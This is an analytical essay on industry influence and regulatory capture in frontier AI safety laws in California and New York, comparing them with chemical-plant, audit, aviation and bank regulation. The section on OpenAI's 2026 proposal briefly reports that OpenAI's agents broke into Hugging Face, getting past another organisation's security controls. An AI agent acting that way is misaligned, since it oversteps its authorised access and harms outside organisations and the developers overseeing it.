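| Most reportable incidents must now involve death, injury or catastrophic harm | Business Software Alliance | A broad definition would produce too many trivial reports |
| Maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | Trade groups, which still called $1 million excessive | Fines should not punish honest paperwork errors |

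The audit requirement is the best-documented case. In a letter of 21 August, the Business Software Alliance (2025) told legislators that the requirement was premature even with a start date in 2030. It argued that companies had no reliable way to choose an auditor and that auditors had no agreed standard to apply. About two weeks later, the bill no longer included the audit. The alliance's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, but membership doesn't show that either company asked for this change or agreed with everything in the letter.

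The alliance had a point about standards, because an auditor can't easily judge whether a developer has kept a vague promise. The July version of the bill partly addressed this problem by requiring auditors to report any passage in a safety plan that was too unclear to check. Without the audit, nobody has to look for such passages. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that catching a developer that broke its promises would now depend almost entirely on an employee speaking up.

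A smaller change can also be traced clearly to the Chamber of Commerce's coalition. The July bill required developers to describe their precautions "in specific detail", and the coalition objected that this would tie developers to outdated methods and help attackers. The final act requires only a description of how a developer "approaches" each subject, and in September the coalition thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail.

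The trade groups did not get what they wanted on the revenue threshold. They asked for it to be removed, arguing that the law should depend on how dangerous a model is. They pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model, and quoted the governor's working group, which had also advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. The legislature kept the threshold and raised it to $500 million a year. This did little for the five companies that are probably large frontier developers today, since all of them earn more than that. It helped companies with revenue between the old and new thresholds, which now have only the light duties. OpenAI's request came closest to this change, but it didn't include a figure, and OpenAI gained nothing directly from the increase.

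The new penalties were lighter in some ways and stricter in others. Under the July version, a developer that unknowingly broke the law without endangering anyone faced a fine of at most $10,000, and for a first violation it could avoid the fine by fixing the problem within 30 days. The $10 million maximum applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a serious danger. The September version set a single maximum of $1 million, adjusted for severity, and dropped the grace period. The trade groups had asked for a grace period of at least 60 days. They also failed to remove the special whistleblower rules and the requirement that developers send the state summaries of internal risks every three months.

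The committee's phrase about "opposition concerns" is good evidence that the opponents had influence. It doesn't show how much, because Governor Newsom had more power over the bill than any company did. He had vetoed the previous bill and could veto this one. In CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked intensively on the amendments with stakeholders, including the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, described the final round as a negotiation with the administration and other stakeholders. Newsom may have wanted the cuts for his own reasons, or he may have passed on what companies told him in private, and the published letters don't show which.

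Having many more supporters than opponents did not protect the audit. The committee's September register lists more than 50 organisations in favour of SB 53, including unions, parents' groups and safety researchers. It lists nine that opposed the bill or wanted it amended, all business or trade associations. This fits Olson's theory, in which the size of each member's stake matters more than the number of members. But the supporters did get a bill, and in the CalMatters transcript Billen calls its final version California's chance to take "an essential step forward".

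### New York adopts California's fines

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

When Hochul signed the original act, she gave her reason in a memorandum, writing that the act would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", DWT reports. That is a reason to define the duties more clearly, but it doesn't explain why the fines should fall to a tenth of their original level. More likely, New York was copying California, where the maximum was already $1 million. The public record doesn't make clear who, if anyone, asked for the lower fines. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the act when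 Hochul signed it and called for a federal law as well, but that isn't evidence that either of them asked for smaller penalties.

Even before the tenfold cut, the fines were small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $10 million in under four and a half hours. The cut to the repeat penalty mattered more, because a $30 million fine could have cancelled the profit from skipping the safety test in the earlier example, if the state was certain to catch the company.

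The amendments weakened the act in some ways, but they also added provisions that companies are unlikely to have requested. They created the new office in the Department of Financial Services, gave it broad power to make rules, and charged large developers for its costs.

California's and New York's laws cover the same few developers, so a concession in one state can become the model for the next. Whoever persuaded California to accept a $1 million maximum fine in September 2025 also helped set New York's first-offence fine six months later, even if they never lobbied in New York. Chemical companies have less chance to benefit this way because the main accident rules for their plants are already federal.

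### Companies that disagree

Frontier developers have seldom taken a common position. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, Elon Musk of xAI supported it, and Anthropic asked for changes. The evidence of Anthropic's influence is unusually direct, because ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quotes Wiener as saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, though not everything it wanted. The amended bill replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and limited the attorney general's power to seek fines. Newsom vetoed it, so the concessions to Anthropic never became law.

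Anthropic then supported SB 53, and was the only leading developer among the registered supporters. In its letter to the committee, it argued that the bill would turn practices that it and its main rivals already followed into legal duties. It warned that without such a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. Under Stigler's theory, Anthropic's support may have been self-interested, since a law that requires what a company already does costs that company little and its slower rivals more. A rule may both help Anthropic against xAI and make the public safer, and the letter doesn't show which mattered more to the company.

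OpenAI instead asked Newsom, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that national bodies could run tests involving classified expertise that a state could not. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to working with the federal agency, so the proposal would have let it meet California's requirements with little further effort. The final act is much narrower. It lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise federal standards that are at least as strict as the state's, but a company's signature on a voluntary code isn't enough.

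The other big developers mostly stayed silent in public. At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position on SB 53. Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. A company that belongs to a trade association can let the association object on its behalf, which makes it difficult to trace an amendment to a particular firm. Ten companies should be easier to follow than thousands, but not when they speak through groups with dozens of other members.

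A year later, in August 2026, OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Its definition of these incidents, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, includes conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that no disclosure rule had applied to the break-in.

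An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered the break-in. The July 2025 version required developers to report a loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property. The September amendments removed property damage from that clause, leaving only death and bodily injury. Between the two versions, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group to which OpenAI belonged, had complained that the definition was too broad, though its example was an employee who briefly gained access to model weights through a clerical error. OpenAI was now asking for a wider definition.

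Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes the request as a break with the assumption that all companies prefer fewer regulations. On Stigler's account, which doesn't make that assumption, a leading company may well ask for regulation, and the test of self-interest is whether the rule would hurt its competitors more than itself. Monitoring of training runs would be a burden for every frontier developer, but less of one for a developer that had just been forced to build the systems for it. A company that had recently lost control of its agents also had obvious reasons to want to look responsible, and perhaps to be responsible, so we can't tell its motives from the request alone.

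In September 2026 OpenAI backed four California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Two of them address what had been the main argument against the audits in SB 53. SB 813 would create a framework for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. Anthropic also backed both. In the same month OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

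If auditors become qualified and follow a common standard, the alliance's best objection to compulsory audits will be much weaker. Supporting these bills doesn't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to accepting such audits. Their response to a bill restoring the audit duty removed from SB 53 would show whether they do. Illinois has already provided for audits from 2028, so the industry has not kept them out of every state.

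### Money and quieter influence

The companies' disagreements now extend to elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta has funded political committees of its own.

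These are large sums from very few donors, as Olson would predict, but connecting them with the text of a law is much harder. Leading the Future launched less than two weeks before the September amendments to SB 53, long after most of the arguments over the bill had begun. Its campaign against Bores may make other legislators more cautious, but nobody has shown that it changed a clause of the RAISE Act.

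Spending is generally a poor measure of influence. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. One reason is that opponents often raise money too. Another is that preventing a change is much easier than passing a law, which helped opponents of SB 1047 because they needed only one veto.

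Companies can also influence policy before anyone drafts a bill. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies affect it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials regard as the problem and which solutions they consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried most that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities.

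These interviews show what well-informed people believed in 2024, before most of the events described here. They don't measure how much any law changed. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?* (2025), Shaleen Khanal and colleagues make the related argument that large technology companies can simultaneously influence how a problem is defined, which solutions are chosen and the politics around both. They attribute this to the companies' control of the technology as well as their money, so the argument would also apply to a very large company in an industry with many firms.

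The frontier AI framework is a good example of agenda-setting. California and New York could have begun with a licence, a ban on certain models or strict liability for harm, but they chose a document that the leading companies had already written. This may have been sensible, for the reasons usually given for planning laws. The amendment histories begin after that choice, so counting amendments will miss what may have been the industry's greatest influence.

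### Four changes to the chemical rule

The EPA's Risk Management Program covers thousands of plants, yet the EPA has rewritten the programme's accident-prevention duties three times since 2017 and has proposed to do so again. This suggests that an industry doesn't need to consist of a few large firms to get its rules changed.

The first rewrite followed a fertiliser explosion that killed 15 people in West, Texas, in 2013. The Obama administration published the new rule in January 2017, a week before it left office. The rule required outside audits after accidents, and made refineries, chemical plants and paper mills study safer technologies. Within weeks, chemical and oil industry associations asked the Trump administration to reconsider it, and a group of states led by Louisiana made a similar request. They objected to the cost and argued that some of the required disclosures could help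 terrorists. In 2019 the EPA withdrew most of the new prevention duties.

The Biden administration restored many of them in 2024 and also required some plants to adopt safer technology instead of only studying it. Trade associations asked for another reversal soon after President Trump returned to office in 2025, and the EPA published its proposal in February 2026.

The party in the White House can explain why the EPA twice tightened the rule and twice moved to loosen it, since each change of direction followed a change of president. The trade groups' demands and the number of plants stayed much the same throughout, so they cannot explain the reversals. Industry's requests probably affected which duties the EPA cut and how quickly, but they succeeded only when the administration was already sympathetic.

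The people who live near the plants also organised, although they far outnumber the companies and each has less money at stake. When the EPA tried to postpone the 2017 rule by almost two years, community groups, environmental groups and several states sued. A federal appeals court overturned the delay in 2018. Olson's theory would have predicted a weaker response from the residents.

Yet the theory fits better when the savings are divided among the plants. The EPA expects the 2026 proposal to save industry at least $235 million a year. Spread evenly over 12,000 facilities, that is just under $20,000 a year each, which is too little for any one plant to pay for a lobbying campaign.

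Most of the savings come from repealing the duty to adopt safer technology, which the 2024 rule applied only to certain refineries and chemical manufacturers. These two industries own roughly 1,500 of the programme's facilities. A farm-supply dealer with a tank of ammonia never had the duty, so it would save nothing from the repeal. If, for illustration, the 1,500 plants received 80% of the savings, each would save about $125,000 a year, while the other 10,500 would save about $4,500 each.

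| Group | Facilities | Saving per facility each year |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities, if savings were equal | 12,000 | $19,600 |
| Refineries and chemical manufacturers, with 80% of the savings | 1,500 | $125,000 |
| All other facilities, with 20% | 10,500 | $4,500 |

Large companies own many plants, which concentrates the savings further. At $125,000 a plant, a company with 16 would save $2 million a year, so it could pay for the imaginary campaign alone and recover the cost within a year. At most 93 companies could own 16 of the 1,500 plants each, and the real number must be far lower. The American Chemistry Council, the main trade association for chemical manufacturers, has only about 190 member companies. It has spent well over $10 million a year on federal lobbying, compared with roughly $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. The companies that own the 12,000 facilities on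 the EPA's list therefore include a group small enough, and with enough to gain, to organise as Olson described.

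## Does close supervision of a few firms lead to capture?

A company that fails to weaken a law can still hope for lenient enforcement. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite wrote that long relationships between officials and managers can both help and undermine enforcement. If the two sides expect to deal with each other for years, they have a reason to keep their promises and can solve many problems without going to court, but they also have time to start trading favours. An inspector who sees a chemical plant once in 25 years has little chance to build cooperation or trade favours, while an official responsible for five AI developers may talk to each of them every week.

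Officials may favour a firm because they hope to work there, rely on it for information, share its outlook, depend on its fees for funding, or fear the damage that punishing it would do. Some of these pressures are much stronger when officials supervise only a few firms.

### How much evidence shows capture?

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people often allege capture on weak evidence. A critic may point only to a decision that pleased an industry, or to an official who used to work in it, but a decision can please an industry and still be right. Under Carpenter's stricter test, the critic must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry wanted this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

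A dispute about American auditors shows how hard this test is to pass. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. About 1,440 firms were registered with it at the end of 2025, though many did not audit listed companies, according to Accounting Today's *Most PCAOB registered firms didn't do audits* (2026). Each year the PCAOB inspects the firms that regularly audit more than 100 companies, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. Few firms qualify for yearly inspections. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, counts six in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The number is probably higher, because Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports annual findings for eight mid-sized firms.

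Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found serious deficiencies in 20% of the audits they checked at the four largest firms in 2024, but in 8% in 2025. Kramer puts the odds of a fall this big by chance at 1 in 14,000. He suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB also dated its reports on the four firms up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms had persuaded it to drop findings.

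Kramer admits that any explanation is speculative. His calculation shows that luck is unlikely, but not whether audits got better or inspections got gentler. The law keeps the inspection process confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any firm asked the board to remove a finding, let alone whether the finding was correct. The evidence justifies questions from Congress, but it doesn't meet Carpenter's test.

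Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should. Proof that a firm has influenced its regulator is therefore not enough to justify abolishing the regulator.

### Hope of a job

An earlier case at the same regulator offers much better evidence of wrongdoing. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined. KPMG wanted better results, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted, Sweet took the confidential list of audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and gave it to his new superiors. He also pressed KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector. Before KPMG offered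 her a job, she sent him a confidential document and told him about a cancelled inspection.

The scheme became more useful to KPMG in March 2016, when Jeffrey Wada telephoned Holder and read her the names of 13 clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Wada was still an inspector at the PCAOB and had just missed a promotion. KPMG had already issued its audit opinions, but it was still within the 45 days that auditors had to assemble their final files. Its staff went back over the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes. To hide the reason, a partner told colleagues that this was routine work on all 35 banks in an internal programme.

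Banks set aside allowances for loans that may go bad, and inspectors had often criticised KPMG's audits of these allowances. In 2016 the inspectors had no comments on KPMG's work on the banks' general allowances. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in this area in six. The difference suggests that the leak had made KPMG's work look much better than it was.

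The scheme ended in 2017, when a KPMG partner became suspicious of a warning about an inspection and the firm reported the matter to the PCAOB. KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC, which also penalised it for staff who had cheated on training exams. Six people were convicted, but courts had thrown out all six convictions by March 2024 (Bloomberg Government, *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger*, 2024). Prosecutors had concluded that the inspection plans did not count as property under the fraud law they had used. The six remained barred from practising before the SEC. The PCAOB also fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise his staff (PCAOB, 2022).

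Prosecutors alleged that Wada hoped for a job at KPMG, according to Going Concern's *Turns Out the Secret PCAOB Inspection List Isn’t Intangible Property*. His case shows that a firm can corrupt individual inspectors without capturing the agency, since the PCAOB was deceived. The small number of large firms helped the scheme, because the PCAOB inspected dozens of KPMG's audits every year and one well-placed inspector could give the firm a lot of useful information. A chemical plant, which inspectors rarely visit, has much less to gain from hiring one of them.

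Officials might go easy on a company in return for a future job. They might also be strict, because a company or law firm will pay more for somebody who has shown skill in difficult cases. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) followed the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, which fits the second explanation better. But these are overall flows of staff, which don't show how each official treated the bank that later hired them.

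Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) came closer to measuring this by studying 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Enforcement was tougher when the lawyers later joined law firms that defended clients against the SEC, although there was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found the opposite among patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

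One possible reason for the difference is how visible the work is. Every firm in the industry can see how tough a trial lawyer is, while few people notice the many small decisions a patent examiner makes. Much of the work under the AI laws will resemble the examiner's. For example, if an official in New York accepts a vague summary of internal risks, only the developer is likely to know.

An AI official also has few possible employers in the industry, so offending one could rule out a fifth of them. But these companies are rivals, and one may be glad to hire an official who was strict with another. The effect of having so few companies is therefore less certain for the pressure from job prospects than for the other pressures.

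People already move between AI developers and government institutes. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs note that Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They recommend copying the institute's recruitment methods, which include unusually high pay and recruiting trips to California. In the United States, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic the next year.

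These moves are not evidence of capture. Neither institute could fine a developer, and a government that refused to hire anyone from the industry would struggle to find people who could test a frontier model. The KPMG case suggests a more specific danger, that an evaluator who leaves for a developer could take secret test questions along, and the developer could train its model to answer them well. Institutes can guard against this by replacing the questions after somebody leaves, much as the PCAOB replaced the compromised bank audits with ten new ones.

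### Dependence on a firm's information

Aircraft regulators have long let manufacturers do part of the checking. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to decide on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. These employees are meant to handle familiar, low-risk items, while the FAA keeps the new and dangerous ones. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

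The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing did not classify the software as critical to safety, so the FAA gave it less attention. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test and was not required to. In 2016, one of the employees authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns about the software inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the agency. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

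The committee's staff blamed regulatory capture, among other causes. Their best evidence is that FAA managers twice overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 49% of FAA staff who answered a later survey doubted that safety concerns would be addressed.

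This is fairly strong evidence that the FAA deferred to Boeing, but weaker evidence that capture caused the crashes. Neither of the overruled objections concerned MCAS, and even a fully independent regulator can be fooled if it doesn't know about a test. The FAA had delegated work to industry for over 50 years, and deaths per passenger on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% in the two decades before the crashes. Delegation may have worked well for familiar parts but badly for a new one whose danger only Boeing could see.

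The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the agency. By then Congress had passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, lets the FAA approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees.

If officials can learn about a technology only from the firms they regulate, having few firms makes them more dependent on what each one tells them. A chemical inspector who doubts one plant's claim about the cost of a valve can ask a hundred others. The FAA had no second American maker of large passenger jets to ask. An official who oversees five AI developers can check one developer's claim with the other four, although all five may want the official to believe the same thing. But a regulator with few firms has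 more time to learn how each one works, if it has access.

California and New York depend on developers' information even more than the FAA did, because they leave all the required risk assessment to the companies. But neither state certifies that a model is safe, so an attorney general who sues over a dangerous one has no earlier approval to defend. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, and admitting a serious flaw meant admitting its own mistake.

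### A shared outlook

Officials can also adopt the industry's views without wanting anything from it. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this "cultural capture" in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. He suggests that officials are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, admire or know socially. This effect is stronger when there are few firms, because officials deal with the same people so often. An examiner stationed in one bank may spend more time with its managers than with anyone who could be hurt if the bank failed.

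The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had teams of supervisors inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why they had missed the danger. Beim's confidential 2009 report described a culture in which staff were afraid to speak up, looked for consensus and deferred to the banks. One person he interviewed told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

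The New York Fed hired more specialists in response. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to change her finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts. In one, a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal "legal but shady". His team did little to challenge the deal.

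The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed Segarra for her findings. A court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. Her recordings and Beim's interviews agree about the culture, which makes both more believable. But they can't show how often deference changed a decision, because nobody had comparable recordings from another regulator. The Federal Reserve study described earlier is evidence on the other side, since it linked closer supervision to less risk-taking. However, it is weak evidence about a bank as large as Goldman, which has no close match in another district.

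Goldman had a similar but smaller scandal than KPMG's in 2014. Rohit Bansal, whom it had just hired from the New York Fed, obtained confidential documents about a bank from a former colleague at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's Department of Financial Services and $36 million to the Federal Reserve. The department now houses New York's AI office and already has some experience of policing this kind of leak.

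AI officials could come to share the outlook of developers' safety teams even without working in their offices. They belong to the same small circle of specialists, read the same papers and worry about the same dangers. This may make them stricter about biological weapons than outsiders would be, but also slow to question an assumption that everyone in the circle holds.

### Fees and the fear of doing harm

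If five AI developers funded a regulator through equal fees, each would provide 20% of the regulator's income. With 12,000 chemical plants, each would provide less than 0.01%. A company's share gives it power over the regulator only if the company can take its money elsewhere.

American savings banks could once switch to a different federal regulator by changing their type of charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated them, depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual, the largest savings bank, supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but that the office had failed to force the bank to fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

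New York's charge on large developers is safer. A developer can't choose another regulator, and the New York State Senate's act forbids it to operate a frontier model in the state without paying. The companies share the AI office's costs, so if one of five equal payers left the state, the other four would each pay 25% instead of 20% and the office would lose nothing. The developers do all have a reason to want a small budget, since they pay for every extra employee, but they are more likely to ask the governor or the legislature for one than the officials who supervise them.

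Fear of harming an important company is harder to remove. In 2002 the Justice Department prosecuted Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, and the firm collapsed. Three years later, prosecutors had evidence that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, but let it avoid a trial by paying $456 million. Many observers thought the prosecutors were reluctant to reduce the four remaining firms to three. That worry was reasonable, so it is difficult to call such restraint capture, but a firm that knows it is too important to close has less reason to obey the law.

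Stopping one of five frontier developers could cut off hospitals, businesses and government departments that rely on its models, whereas closing one chemical plant out of 12,000 would barely affect the public. For now, the risk of disruption can't excuse weak enforcement in California, because a $1 million fine would not endanger any large developer. The risk matters more in Europe, where the AI Office can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

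### Safeguards

SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain few measures to keep enforcers independent:

| Safeguard | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of officials | No | No |
| Waiting period before an official joins a developer | No | No |
| Formal role for public-interest groups | No, but anyone can report an incident | No, but anyone can report an incident |
| Published findings about named developers | No | No |
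| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who work on critical safety risks | None in the act, but general labour law applies |
| Several bodies watching the same firms | Emergency office and attorney general | AI office and attorney general |

Rotation limits how long an official stays with one firm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, moves the inspectors it stations at power plants after at most seven years. This should weaken personal ties, but the regulator also loses knowledge of the firm. In 2012 JPMorgan lost over $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that New York Fed staff had recommended a full examination of that office years earlier but never carried it out. One reason was that a reorganisation had replaced much of the team that knew the bank. Rotation would do less damage in AI if an official moved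 from one developer to another, since much of what they had learned would still apply. The AI laws place no inspectors inside companies, so rotation is more relevant to the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed.

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they join a firm they supervised. Senior federal bank examiners have to wait a year. If Sweet had waited a year before joining KPMG, his list of the 2015 inspections would have been out of date. But the rule would not have stopped Wada, who leaked later lists while still at the PCAOB. New York and California have general ethics rules that restrict former officials' dealings with their old agencies, but these don't stop an official from taking a job at a developer. The field is so small that a stricter ban covering all five companies would rule out many of the best jobs open to a specialist, and some specialists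 would never enter government.

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture is to give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat at its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue as the regulator. The regulator could then cooperate with the firm, but the two would struggle to make a corrupt bargain unnoticed. The group could be captured too, so Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete to replace it. Their case rests mainly on game theory, and few regulators have tried the whole scheme.

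A small charity could monitor ten developers, as the Midas Project showed with its complaint about OpenAI, but no charity could monitor 12,000 plants. Neither state gives such a group any of the three rights. The RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue. It requires the AI office to review incident reports from developers but lets the office choose whether to review those from the public.

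Publishing findings lets outsiders notice when a regulator's behaviour changes. Kramer could question the PCAOB's latest results only because the law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection. Publication also gave KPMG a motive to cheat, so a regulator that publishes results has to guard its inspection plans more carefully. California and New York will publish anonymised totals, which would hide a decision to go easy on one developer.

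Good evidence shows that employees reveal misconduct that regulators miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them and the SEC 7%. Somebody inside KPMG exposed its scheme, but the Boeing employee who had doubts about MCAS kept them within the company.

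SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The company must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the employee monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learns that the company skipped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking and may not protect a warning about a danger that breaks no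 law.

New York's general labour law is broader in this respect. It covers employees, former employees and some contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. In Europe, the chairs of the drafting process thought existing protections had gaps and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel. The European Commission opened the channel in November 2025.

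These rules all cover people who report a developer. Someone like Segarra, who worked for the regulator, is more likely to expose capture of the enforcer, but staff of the state offices have only the ordinary protections for public employees.

The best evidence for having several regulators comes from banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Because both examined the same banks, differences between banks couldn't explain the gap. The paper found more support for worries about the local economy and differences in resources as explanations than for examiners' hopes of industry jobs. Whatever the reason, the rotation meant that a bank with a lenient state examiner soon faced a stricter federal one.

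The largest AI developers are in a similar position, because California, New York and the European Union all watch them. A company that won over New York's office would still have to deal with the others. New York's act also requires its AI office to consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, which makes it harder for one office to hide a problem. But the office doesn't have to send them, and two regulators can each assume that the other is acting. When the New York Fed put off its examination of JPMorgan's investment office, it didn't tell the bank's other federal supervisor about its concerns.
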